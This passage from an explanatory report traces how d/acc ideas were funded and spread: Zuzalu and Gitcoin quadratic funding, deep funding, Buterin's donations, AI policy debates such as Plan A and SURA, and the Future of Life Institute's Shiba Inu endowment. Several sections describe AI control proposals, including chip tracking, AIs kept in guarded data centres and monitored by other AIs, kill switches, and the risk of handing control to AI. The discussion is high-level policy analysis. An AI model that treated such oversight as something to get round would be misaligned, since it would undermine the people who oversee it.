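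The same arithmetic makes cheating profitable. If the person with $100 opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each, the result rises from zero to 9,900. Programmers call this a Sybil attack. Anyone who runs a quadratic funding round therefore has to decide how to recognise a real person, which affects who gets a say in the funding.

### The Zuzalu rounds

In 2024 Zuzalu's organisers used quadratic funding to support pop-ups and the software they needed. Two rounds ran on Gitcoin from 30 January to 23 February. The *Zuzalu Q1-Events Round* had a matching pool of 166.5 units of an unnamed token, worth $418,213, and the *Zuzalu Q1-Tech Round* had one of 83.5 units, worth $209,735. Each unit was worth about $2,512, which fits the price of ether at the time, and the amounts match those in the slides for the *Town Hall + ETH 10yr anniversary*.

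According to those slides, the pools were the same size in the second quarter. Gitcoin published rules for second-quarter rounds that ran from 23 July to 6 August, which confirms that they were planned, but the slides are the only evidence for the sums. If the slides are right, the four pools totalled 500 ether, or about $1.3 million at the first quarter's price.

In the first quarter, 4,068 donors gave $130,846 to events and 4,686 gave $69,317 to technology. The matching money was about three times the donations. Gitcoin lists 41 event projects and 33 technology projects, but only 32 and 28 appear as funded in the slides, so some applicants probably got no match.

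The technology round included a tool for anonymous identities, a system in which people vouch for each other, and software for amateurs who record brain activity, all of which would fit at a d/acc day. The events list included Edge City, but also a company selling internet privacy, a marketplace for recipes and a campaign to support Indigenous lawsuits against pipelines. The rounds are linked to d/acc through people, because they mainly paid for the network that later hosted d/acc events.

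*Retrospective of the Zuzalu Gitcoin Rounds and Suggestions* is an account by the manager of an earlier Zuzalu round, held in August 2023. Leger phoned to offer the manager the job at $35 an hour. The manager and three organisers chose projects by looking through applicants' websites and Twitter accounts and considering whether they knew the applicants. The criteria openly favoured people who had been at Zuzalu. For the first quarter of 2024, Buterin, Leger and others approached a volunteer to run the rounds. By the second quarter the community was electing three stewards for each round, which was fairer, though the voters were still Zuzalu people.

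The events round also caused arguments about what counted as a Zuzalu event. A retreat for a few friends could apply alongside an eight-week village with 200 people. The manager suggested requiring events to last at least two weeks, have 50 to 300 residents and follow a schedule that participants create together, partly so that grants would not pay for friends to go on holiday.

Checking donors' identities was harder. In the 2023 round, donors had to collect "stamps" for an online passport, and many found the process excruciating or could not collect enough. In the first quarter of 2024, the organisers divided half the matching money according to the choices of people with a Zupass, Zuzalu's digital pass, and the other half according to everyone else's. In the second quarter, only people who had attended Zuzalu or lived at ZuConnect could donate, up to 0.1 ether each.

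That rule made fake accounts almost useless. It also cut the electorate from more than 4,000 donors in each round to probably not many more than 500, judging by the number of residents. The organisers said they had followed a suggestion from "the round funder", whom they did not name, so a single donor had influenced who could vote on the donor's money. The funder was probably Buterin, since he had helped find the previous manager and the retrospective thanks him for his support.

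### Popularity, insiders and Gitcoin's later rounds

Buterin accepts that quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign, and people give to applications they can see and overlook the obscure code underneath. At the first Zuzalu, three residents formed a "Hype Squad" to help 28 projects with their campaigns. They held a dinner for grantees, a party, and a workshop with free pizza for about 50 people, where they helped newcomers set up the online passport. The squad also raised money for itself. According to Gitcoin, 952 people gave it $981, about a dollar each, but it received only $141 in matching money.

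Gitcoin's 2025 programme, Gitcoin Grants 24, included two quadratic funding rounds with $300,000 in matching money. Luz's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* counts 1,286 donors and 64 projects across the two rounds. In the larger one, for developer tools, Gitcoin reports that donors gave $29,739 and the matching fund added $200,000. Ten of the 55 projects reached the limit of $10,000 in matching money per project, and together they received half the fund.

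Human Passport, a tool for proving that an account belongs to a real person, had the widest support, with donations from 604 of the 1,028 donors. Giveth, the platform that ran the round, explained that donors needed a Passport score or stamps to qualify for matching. The most widely supported project was therefore a tool that donors had just used, which suggests that Buterin's point about visibility applies even among specialists.

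The organisers partly addressed the problem of fake donors by using a formula that gives less weight to donors who tend to support the same projects, on the theory that agreement between strangers is better evidence of broad support. They then looked for suspicious accounts by hand. Removing those accounts made no practical difference to the results, presumably because the formula had already discounted them.

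Optimism uses a small expert panel instead of a crowd. It pays for useful work after people have done it, and a limited number of "badge holders" decide who deserves the money. Buterin thinks popularity matters less in this system than with a crowd, but close personal ties with the badge holders matter more. He also acknowledges a broader suspicion that public goods funding goes to whatever sounds good and to socially skilled insiders.

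### Deep funding

Buterin's own attempt to avoid both problems is deep funding. People are bad at saying what something is worth in absolute terms. In a study he cites, respondents offered to pay about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. He therefore asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a particular outcome, and by how much.

The answers go into a dependency graph, a map of which projects relied on which others. Suppose a wallet application earns $30 from a $100 fund. If jurors attribute 60 percent of its success to two software libraries, and judge one library twice as important as the other, the wallet keeps $12, the first library gets $12 and the second gets $6. Part of each library's share may go to the older code it relied on, so money can reach programmers the donors have never heard of.

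A large graph has too many pairs for jurors to compare them all, so each juror gets a small random sample and can take time over it. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all the links, and the organisers combine the models, giving more weight to those that agree best with the jurors. Buterin describes the AIs as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. Random sampling makes it hard for a project to lobby the juror who will judge it, and the open competition keeps any one company's AI from determining the result alone.

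Gitcoin tried a version of this in its 2025 programme, which had $350,000 for Ethereum developer tools. Fifty evaluators made about 500 evaluations covering 98 code repositories, and the organisers used prediction markets to produce the full set of estimates. If each evaluation compared one pair of repositories, the evaluators judged at most about a tenth of the 4,753 possible pairs, and the rest had to come from the markets.

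The trial is good evidence that the method can distribute real money at this scale. It is much weaker evidence that the money went to the right projects, because there is no agreed measure of what a repository is worth. The trial also gave a few people a lot of influence. Fifty evaluators steered more money than the 1,028 donors in the quadratic round did, although traders also influenced the allocation.

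Deep funding would be harder to use for much of d/acc. Software usually lists the other programs it needs, so a first draft of its dependency graph is easy to make. A vaccine or an air filter depends on decades of papers, instruments and training that aren't listed in any file. Buterin hopes the crypto community will make these methods work in its own projects first, as the trial tries to do, so that open science can use them later.

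### Money that carries the name

People in the Ethereum community have announced plans for d/acc funding more readily than actual money. In *building a d/combinator*, a talk at the EthCC conference on 31 March 2026, 1sla.eth (2026) proposed a Swiss incubator in which groups of start-ups and pop-up villages would feed a permanent hub. The speaker's premise was that Ethereum has capital but no reliable way to produce lasting teams. The abstract does not mention a sum. Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor that uses its own variant of the label, def/acc, comes from outside this network.

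Three days later Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of Gitcoin, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on catastrophic risk, published a harsher assessment, *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026). They wrote that "d/acc is a banner without an army" and that nobody had properly mapped the field or checked whether the projects that claimed to be defensive really were.

Owocki and Schmachtenberger would ask whether each project's product works, whether it would help defenders if it succeeded or attackers could take it over, and whether it can support itself or will always need donations. The second question addresses an objection Nielsen raised in 2023, that many defensive tools can also serve attackers. An AI that detects deepfakes, for instance, could help someone make better ones. Owocki and Schmachtenberger wanted venture capital for companies that could earn money, donations for standards and research, and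 a mixture for projects in between.

They also criticised dependence on one donor, writing that a defensive technology with a single funder has the kind of fragility d/acc is supposed to prevent. Yet they thought the Ethereum ecosystem should be the main funder, partly because d/acc's success would make Ethereum more valuable. That reasoning is plausible for secure hardware and privacy tools, but a nasal vaccine seems unlikely to raise the price of ether. They left the mapping and vetting to a body that could bring funders together, and their description of it sounds a lot like Gitcoin.

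Gitcoin's own 2025 programme had no d/acc category. According to Gitcoin's *Announcing* (2025), the programme had about $1.8 million for six areas: developer tools, privacy, making networks work together, research on public goods, adoption, and markets that produce information. Privacy and information markets overlap with d/acc, but none of the six areas covered health or physical resilience. Gitcoin also planned $75,000 for pop-ups, but dropped it in an amended vote that added $100,000 for privacy.

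The Ethereum Foundation has supported pop-ups without using the label "defensive accelerationism". It helped pay for muBuenos, a six-week pop-up for developers in Buenos Aires (Ethereum Foundation, 2024), and supported Edge City's villages in 2025 (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). Its grant lists don't give an amount for either.

Octant is also connected to d/acc through people, as its founder, Julian Zawistowski, spoke at the Buenos Aires d/acc day. The Golem Foundation, which built Octant, set aside 100,000 ether and earns a return by staking it, which means locking it up to help run the Ethereum network. People who lock up Golem's own token receive a share of the return, which they can keep or donate to projects, and Octant matches the donations. Octant funds public goods in general, so a grant from it is a d/acc grant only if the project's own work makes it one. The arrangement has an advantage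 for long-term work because the original ether is not spent.

### How much depends on Buterin and on ether

| Date | Source | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Link to d/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Balvi | Patient-Led Research Collaborative | $3 million | Same aims |
| September 2022 | Balvi | Long Covid research initiative | $15 million | Same aims |
| November 2023 | Kanro | PolyBio Research Foundation | $15 million | Same aims |
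| Early 2024 | Zuzalu rounds | Pop-ups and their software | 250 ether, $0.6 million | People |
| Mid-2024 | Zuzalu rounds | Pop-ups and their software | 250 ether | People |
| 2024 and 2025 | Ethereum Foundation | muBuenos, Edge City | Not listed | People |
| Late 2025 | Gitcoin and co-funders | Six areas of Ethereum work | $1.8 million | Same aims, in part |
| Early 2026 | Buterin | Open hardware and software | About $35 million | Same aims |
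| Spring 2026 | 1sla.eth; Owocki and Schmachtenberger | Proposed incubator and fund | No sum | Under the label |

The items with an amount add up to about $71 million, counting both Zuzalu quarters at the same price. About $68 million of that, or 96 percent, came from Buterin or his funds, even if somebody else paid for the Zuzalu rounds. These figures assume that he spends all the proceeds from his ether on open technology. They leave out Octant, the unlisted grants, the $10 million he promised for Covid research, and whatever else Balvi has spent of its $100 million. Other donors would have to add about $5 million to lower his share to 90 percent.

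Crypto prices affect nearly all of this money. Balvi exists because Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency, were briefly worth a fortune. However, CryptoRelief returned a sum fixed in dollars, so a later crash in the coins may not have hurt Balvi's grantees. The Zuzalu pools were in ether, and the 250 ether that organisers shared out in early 2024 would have been worth about a quarter less two years later.

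Buterin's capacity to give more is the most exposed to the price of ether. After his sales he still held over 224,000 ether, worth about $429 million, according to Value The Markets. On one evening that February, ether fell from $1,957 to $1,856 after news about American tariffs, cutting the value of his holding by about $23 million, more than Kanro had given PolyBio.

Other crypto funders would have trouble making up for a shortfall, because they hold the same asset. According to Gitcoin's *Engage Avantgarde for Strategic Asset Management of the Matching Pool*, its members voted to keep 70 percent of the matching fund in ether by default and 30 percent in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value. With that mix, the fund would lose about a third of its value if ether halved. By the 2025 programme, Gitcoin was planning to hold more stablecoins.

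## How far the label reached into AI policy

Legislators, officials, think tanks and AI companies could also advance d/acc, and they have far more money and authority than crypto donors. They could use the name or pursue the same ideas under another one. Buterin and the other organisers could join the argument over AI rules themselves.

Policy ideas that resemble d/acc are weak evidence of its influence, because the ideas are older than the name. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "differential technological development", the idea that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. An official who wants better defences may have got the idea from Bostrom, from later researchers or from dealing with a cyberattack. The influence is clear only when somebody cites d/acc or credits Buterin.

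### An interview and a start-up programme

The clearest case of the label reaching AI policy came in May 2024, when Entrepreneur First, which helps people found technology companies, announced a programme called def/acc, short for defensive acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's essay inspired the programme. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, had co-led the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. He called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today".

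The programme paid participants a stipend that covered twelve weeks of living costs while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in the company. It then spent another twelve weeks, in London or San Francisco, preparing the founders to raise their first large sum from outside investors. Applicants did not need a business idea, and those who heard about the programme on the 80,000 Hours podcast got extra time to apply.

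Entrepreneur First is not part of the Ethereum community, so the label had found a funder outside it within six months. The programme partly answers Nielsen's question of how to fund defence that markets undersupply, but investors need a company that can sell something and grow. A company making germ detectors for hospitals might qualify, while an open-source vaccine that any factory may copy would probably still need a donor.

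The new spelling also narrowed the idea, because it kept only defence from the meanings of Buterin's "d". Clifford described defensive acceleration as "building better defensive technology", which does not specify who controls it. A company that sold secret security software to a single government would fit Clifford's description, but it would be close to what Buterin warned about when he described d/acc without decentralization.

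Clifford knew ministers and officials, but he launched the def/acc start-up programme as an investor, and it did not commit the government to anything. Its terms show what Entrepreneur First wanted, but judging whether it worked would require evidence about the companies it produced and their sales. The Foresight Institute is another, looser link outside crypto. Allison Duettmann connected its work to d/acc in a talk, but she gave the talk at Buterin's own event in Berkeley.

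The interview that advertised def/acc brought d/acc to people who already worried about AI. Wiblin, the host, pointed out that the 2023 essay had pleased two opposing camps. He believed it was the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of extinction, had ever shared with approval. The essay was partly an answer to Andreessen's own manifesto. But sharing a post is a small commitment, and the essay did not ask either camp to support a particular law.

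Buterin thought he had won over both sides by taking the fear of totalitarianism as seriously as the fear of extinction. Many people see safety proposals as a way to create a Big Brother that no one can escape.

Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 percent, slightly down from 10 percent the year before. Progress between early 2023 and early 2024 had seemed smaller to him than in the previous year, and he saw some signs that companies were taking more care. Wiblin's own estimate was similar, and he called it almost the most inconvenient number. At one in a thousand, the benefits of speeding AI up would far outweigh the danger, and at one in two, carrying on would be crazy, but between 1 and 10 percent it is unclear what to do. Buterin compared this to Covid, which caused such bitter arguments because it was much worse than flu but nowhere near deadly enough for everyone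 to agree on closing everything down.

This exchange helps explain both the appeal of d/acc and its limits as policy. People can support clean air and secure software without agreeing on whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 50, because both are worth having either way. Legislators deciding whether to restrict AI itself cannot avoid that question as easily.

Buterin told Wiblin that many of the missing defences against disease would require no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most. That is about seventy times the total of the grants of known size that Buterin and others gave to d/acc's aims and its network, so only a government or a very large foundation could readily provide it.

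He was much warier of asking governments to pause AI. He thought that enforcing a pause would take something close to global government, and that people with other aims would then fight to control it. They might use it to ban genetic engineering that raises human intelligence, a technology he favours. He added that this distrust extends beyond American libertarians. Countries often restrict American technology partly because they fear American spying, so a safety plan that did not put one state in charge could appeal to foreign officials too. Six months later he offered the soft pause as an attempt at such a plan.

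### Similar ideas under other names

Think tanks use a rival term, "resilience". RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that resilience, the ability to withstand AI incidents and recover from them, matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems. It mainly protects companies' profits and competitive position if things go fairly well, but it could decide whether an organisation or even a country survives if incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains or labour markets. RAND expects this to depend less on how companies develop their models than on how people deploy them and on the society around them.

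Buterin would agree with much of this, since most of his defences are changes to the surrounding society. RAND's researchers, however, present resilience as a source of advantage for those who have it, whereas he wants people to be safe enough that they do not need a strong protector. Both arguments justify an air filter, but a powerful defensive AI that only one country owns could be a great advantage in RAND's terms and a danger in his.

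The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, pays more attention to how widely people share the technology. Its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes several scenarios that policymakers can use to test their plans. In one, "The Plateau", models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning and a shortage of data limits progress. Small, cheap models that run locally then become more useful than the most advanced ones. CFG uses one ending, "A Bright Winter", to ask whether slower and more decentralised AI could bring resilience, trust and wide access. The title of another, "Decentralised Mayhem", suggests that spreading the technology could also go badly.

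CFG's hopeful ending has a lot in common with d/acc, but it depends on AI slowing down by itself, which did not happen. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (late 2026) contrasted the chatbots of two years earlier with AI that was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Buterin therefore has the harder problem of spreading defensive technology while the most advanced models are still improving quickly.

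Other policy researchers want governments to restrict AI directly. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model. Because the parties do not trust each other, inspectors would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People would keep the AI applications they already have.

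This plan and the soft pause both work by limiting computing power. The soft pause was published ten months earlier, but that is not evidence that it led to the plan, because advanced chips are expensive and come from few factories, which makes them an obvious thing for any regulator to control. The proposed agreement also goes well beyond the soft pause, because Buterin did not ask governments to ban research.

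Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, clean-energy investor and novelist, comes closest to Buterin's politics among those who don't use his term. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam 2026) calls this position "plural AI", meaning that many people and organisations should have powerful models. Naam argues that defenders need wide access to AI to secure their own systems, that several competing companies are much less risky than one laboratory, and that people should use AIs to check each other's AIs. His politics do not come from Ethereum; he spent thirteen years at Microsoft and draws on his family's stories of life under a dictatorship in Egypt.

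Naam also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that a single AI model could by itself pose a real risk of extinction. Buterin already takes that possibility seriously, so he cannot rely on wide access alone. He also needs defences that would hold against such a model, or a way to slow its arrival, so d/acc requires more than plural AI does.

### Kokotajlo's challenge and Plan A

The label reached AI forecasters directly in July 2025, when Buterin replied to the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, thanked him for the critique in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and challenged him to write his own scenario. He asked for "1 page on d/acc technologies" and other preparations that people could start at once and that would quietly gather momentum early in the story. Another page would cover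 the point where events diverged from *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo used the term as if his readers would know it, which is good evidence that it had reached people who argue about AI professionally. He was also asking Buterin, who coined it, to do the work. A reader took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a "Vitalik-inspired" version of events. According to Shanzson, Kokotajlo agreed that people could produce more defensive technology if AI took longer than he predicted. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how long AI would take, as was the objection Buterin answered in his January 2025 essay.

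Someone in the same discussion raised the deeper objection that it may not matter much if weaker AIs have bad aims, but it matters enormously that the most powerful ones at any moment have good aims. If that is right, d/acc is wrong to put distributing defensive tools ahead of giving the leading system good aims.

A year later, the AI Futures Project published its own recommendation, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence to 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* presents these events as a recommendation, not a prediction. The story has dozens of parts, but they all depend on an agreement over chips, which Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

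The two governments begin with new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on those two. Both governments tell the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides watch the factories. The governments also find existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and customer records help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent.

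All these chips then go to licensed data centres, and each country can send auditors to the other's sites. Monitoring equipment would let them see what the machines are doing. Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years, and he had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. The goal of letting rivals verify a promise without trusting each other fits d/acc closely, although he described it in the language of arms control.

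The missing 1.5 percent would still be a danger. Alexander reports that a country using hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive lead, which sets one deadline for the plan. There are others because treaties tend to collapse, and because better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university equipment. Buterin had limited his soft pause to a year or two for a similar reason.

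During the delay, the two countries would jointly raise a ceiling on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans, then spend roughly ten years using those AIs to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The AIs would stay locked in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them.

80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan in July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the monitoring hardware would at first cost a few billion dollars, and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data centre. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing it. They could do this with a kill switch, or by attacking data centres placed in third countries, with American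 ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

Plan A differs most sharply from Buterin's approach in that it would give each rival the power to destroy the other's machines, while his soft pause would leave everyone's intact. Plan A also depends on two powerful governments. Other countries would get a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the AIs, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Buterin has objected from the start to small groups making such large decisions for everyone else.

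The plan still overlaps with some of d/acc's aims. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others could check what they were doing, so there would be no single world regulator. In Alexander's account, forecasting tools also develop into AI advisers that voters and politicians trust, an idea similar to Buterin's interest in prediction markets. People would also have ten more years, which they could use to build defences.

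One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it had neglected the politics. By 2028, the reader argued, American leaders would have to believe both that superintelligence was near and that the problem could not be separated from competition with China. A government that believed this would probably take over the AI companies. If the reader is right, Plan A could lead to the concentration of power that Buterin fears, even if that is not its goal.

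The AI Futures Project wrote for people in government. Alexander says the project removed a passage about dividing up galaxies from the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. Kokotajlo discussed the plan on a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Buterin's most prominent d/acc event that year was his debate with Verdon, which a16z crypto published. The difference in audience matters more than the difference in ideas, because a congressional adviser is more likely to come across Lawfare than a crypto investor's recordings.

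### The argument over AI companies' plans

Alexander started another argument that autumn, about whether people who think AI might kill everyone should keep building it. He argued against the view that companies, employees and countries who accept the danger should stop immediately, whatever their rivals do, and warn the public. He coined the name SURA for this view, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".

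Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack, summarised Alexander's position on 2 November. Alexander groups every effort to get a global pause under Plan A, and everything else under Plan C. He prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, so he also wants the best possible Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. They would lose that lead if they stopped on their own. Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C more than a 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka replied that he found it "extremely wild" to expect people to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months.

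*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) described an option between the two. A leading company could pause its research into more capable models, define the pause however it chose, and resume if nobody followed. Meanwhile, its staff would work on safety and products. Irving thought Alexander had attacked a weaker version of the idea.

D/acc fits badly into this debate. If every plan other than a global pause is Plan C, someone who wants to build vaccines, secure chips and widely available defensive AI is grouped with the companies racing for the lead. Buterin rejected that grouping when he joined the argument on 28 November.

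He did so reluctantly, because Alexander had been one of his heroes since he was a teenager. He claimed only "medium confidence" and thought anyone with more confidence about the future of AI was "totally crazy". But he regarded Plan C as functionally the same as a blunt call for America to win, such as one tweeted by an American entrepreneur. The tone differs, but in both cases people say that AI is dangerous, that they are the good ones, and that they should therefore build it first.

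Buterin uses Alexander's earlier writing to argue against him. Alexander had praised "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is one, because it should favour true claims, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that Plan C fails this test because a lead in AI would be just as useful to a company with bad aims, and every company believes its own aims are good. He also applies a version of the golden rule, asking what would happen if everybody acted this way.

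According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin answered that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, the result would be another race. Each could treat a rival's faster work or looser safeguards as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. Pressure to stay ahead would encourage them to keep secrets and trust fewer partners. Buterin also doubted that the leaders would share the gains. He said the major laboratories' plans concentrate on their own countries, and EconoTimes adds that people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to the gains.

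In the 2024 interview, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if AI improves at an ever-increasing rate, a small lead keeps growing, and whoever makes a sudden leap might take over everything. That makes a race much more dangerous, but it is also the best reason to want a careful company in front if nobody can stop the race.

Buterin's alternative includes d/acc, which EconoTimes describes as spreading defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also proposed a "transparent sandbox" that would store different parts of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in different jurisdictions. Presumably no single holder could then run the whole model, so control would depend on several parties agreeing, as it does in the soft pause. Buterin sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their weights, because they reduce the closed companies' advantage.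 For employees who think their work is too dangerous, he sees SURA as one option, along with leaving quietly or moving to work that only benefits society.

Alexander answered within days. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him repeating that he most wants a mutual pause, and that his second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned with safety. But if bargaining fails, he does not think the better side should surrender. He compared this to war, which he hates, though he would not ask good arms manufacturers to stop supplying Ukraine.

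Pace compares the careful AI company to a citizens' militia in Mexico. In his analogy, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, so the militia arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. The two analogies differ over whether a company that builds dangerous AI first is defending people or threatening them. D/acc is supposed to help with that kind of question, but neither Pace's post nor the passage he quotes from Alexander uses the term.

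Other people were also looking for ways to keep humans in charge. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* discussed the charge that AI companies plan, for good reasons, to hand control to their AIs once they trust them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wanted people to use AI to monitor AI, so that well-behaved systems stay ahead of badly behaved ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This is the kind of defensive balance Buterin wants, though Barak cared more about which AIs are ahead than about how many people control them. Mowshowitz thought every alternative he had heard to a handover, except not building superintelligence, was either worse or too unstable to last.

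Buterin was part of this argument by the end of 2026, and Alexander, whose work he had admired for years, answered him. Buterin's ideas spread further than the term "d/acc". His opening case against Plan C draws on Alexander's ethics and does not mention d/acc, though EconoTimes listed "d/acc" among the topics of its report.

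## Whether the crypto base held the label back

Few people who work on AI rules use the term d/acc. The obvious explanation is its origin in crypto, an industry with a record of fraud. But the label could also have stayed small because policy people never went to its events, it gave legislators little to enact, the word was confusing, it depended on Buterin, or think tanks already had their own terms. These causes overlap, and no experiment has separated them, but they would leave different evidence, some of which is easy to look for.

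### Crypto's reputation after FTX

FTX was one of the largest crypto exchanges until November 2022, when it went bankrupt with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. A New York jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud on 2 November 2023, 25 days before Buterin published "My techno-optimism". Bankman-Fried had been among the biggest donors to effective altruism, and his foundation had promised money for AI safety and pandemic prevention. People in those fields had more reason than most to be wary when Buterin, who was also rich from crypto, proposed ideas about AI and vaccines.

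That wariness did not lead all AI safety organisations to keep Buterin at a distance. 80,000 Hours gave him a long and friendly interview in 2024, although it grew out of effective altruism, the movement that FTX embarrassed most. The interview's listed topics included whether crypto has been a disappointment.

Many politicians embraced crypto, although its reputation might have been expected to put them off too. By July 2024 Donald Trump had promised to be the "crypto president" and was about to address a Bitcoin conference, according to Fortune's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin warns against knee-jerk crypto voting* (2024). Buterin was urging people not to choose their political allegiances by who is "pro-crypto". Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder he had answered in 2023, was moving towards Trump. So crypto had powerful allies within two years of the collapse, but they may have harmed the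 label in a different way. An official who wanted strict AI rules could reasonably have taken a crypto label as a sign that its holder was on the other side. This is an inference from who the allies were, since people who avoid a label out of embarrassment seldom publish their reasons.

### What became of the Shiba Inu gift

Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a better test, because it put crypto money into AI policy on a scale no d/acc grant has approached. The creators of the Shiba Inu coin had sent him half of the supply, hoping to use his name in their marketing. He sold what he could, then divided the remainder between CryptoRelief and FLI. As Malwa (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, so few people were buying the coins that Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its half,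 but it got roughly $500 million.

FLI describes the gift on its pages as large without giving a figure, but the size is fairly clear from its accounts. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. They come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarises the tax filings, except for 2025, where they come from FLI's audited *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions received | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
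|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

In 2021 FLI also lost $123.6 million on the sale of assets, which leaves about $547 million, close to Buterin's figure. The filings do not separate his coins from other gifts, but donors gave less than half a million dollars in 2020, so nearly all of the money probably came from him. The $547 million is more than seven times the $71 million of grants and pledges traced to d/acc's aims and its network.

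When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first announced a $25 million grants programme for reducing the risk of human extinction, it named one set of awards the Shiba Inu Grants and another the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. Doctoral students on FLI fellowships at American, British and Canadian universities receive $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research expenses. Buterin's name was therefore familiar in AI safety before he wrote about d/acc.

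Much of the money FLI gave away in 2022, when its assets collapsed, went to a related organisation. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, FLI gave $372.7 million to charitable organisations that year and lost $150.8 million on investments. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, compiled from tax filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the related Lightcone Foundation. Siviq's summary of Lightcone's 2022 filing lists revenue of $163.3 million, which places the transfer in that year. FLI's statements do not name the recipients of the other $210 million or so.

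In 2025 Lightcone sent $45.2 million back to FLI, more than 99 percent of FLI's income. FLI explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that its budget comes from an endowment that Buterin's donation created. The donation, made four years earlier in a joke cryptocurrency, was still paying for FLI's staff.

Those staff work directly on legislation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) promotes AI bills at state and federal level in the United States, and also works in Brussels and at the United Nations. It maintains a website on the European Union's AI Act, according to the site's *About us* page, so officials and companies looking up the law may be using a site that Shiba Inu coins helped pay for. In 2023 FLI gave an AI policy organisation €365,000, about 18 percent of the recipient's budget, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. FLI's *2025 Grants* include a fellowship that starts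 people on AI policy careers in Europe, a faith group in Utah, film and television projects, and research on AI and the family. FLI's claim in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) to be one of the "most significant and established players" in AI policy is self-praise but not absurd.

Crypto money did reach AI policy, then, without the d/acc label, which Buterin coined two and a half years after the gift. The Future Society accepted its grant the year after FTX failed. This counts against the idea that policy people would refuse anything connected with crypto. It isn't conclusive, because the money came from an organisation founded in 2014 with its own reputation. The same people might have hesitated if the Ethereum Foundation had made the offer.

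In 2021, FLI thanked "cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community". It now describes him as a "computer programmer" on its *Finances* page and doesn't mention Shiba Inu there. FLI may have decided after FTX collapsed that crypto looked bad, or someone may simply have rewritten the page.

### Buterin's objection to FLI's campaign

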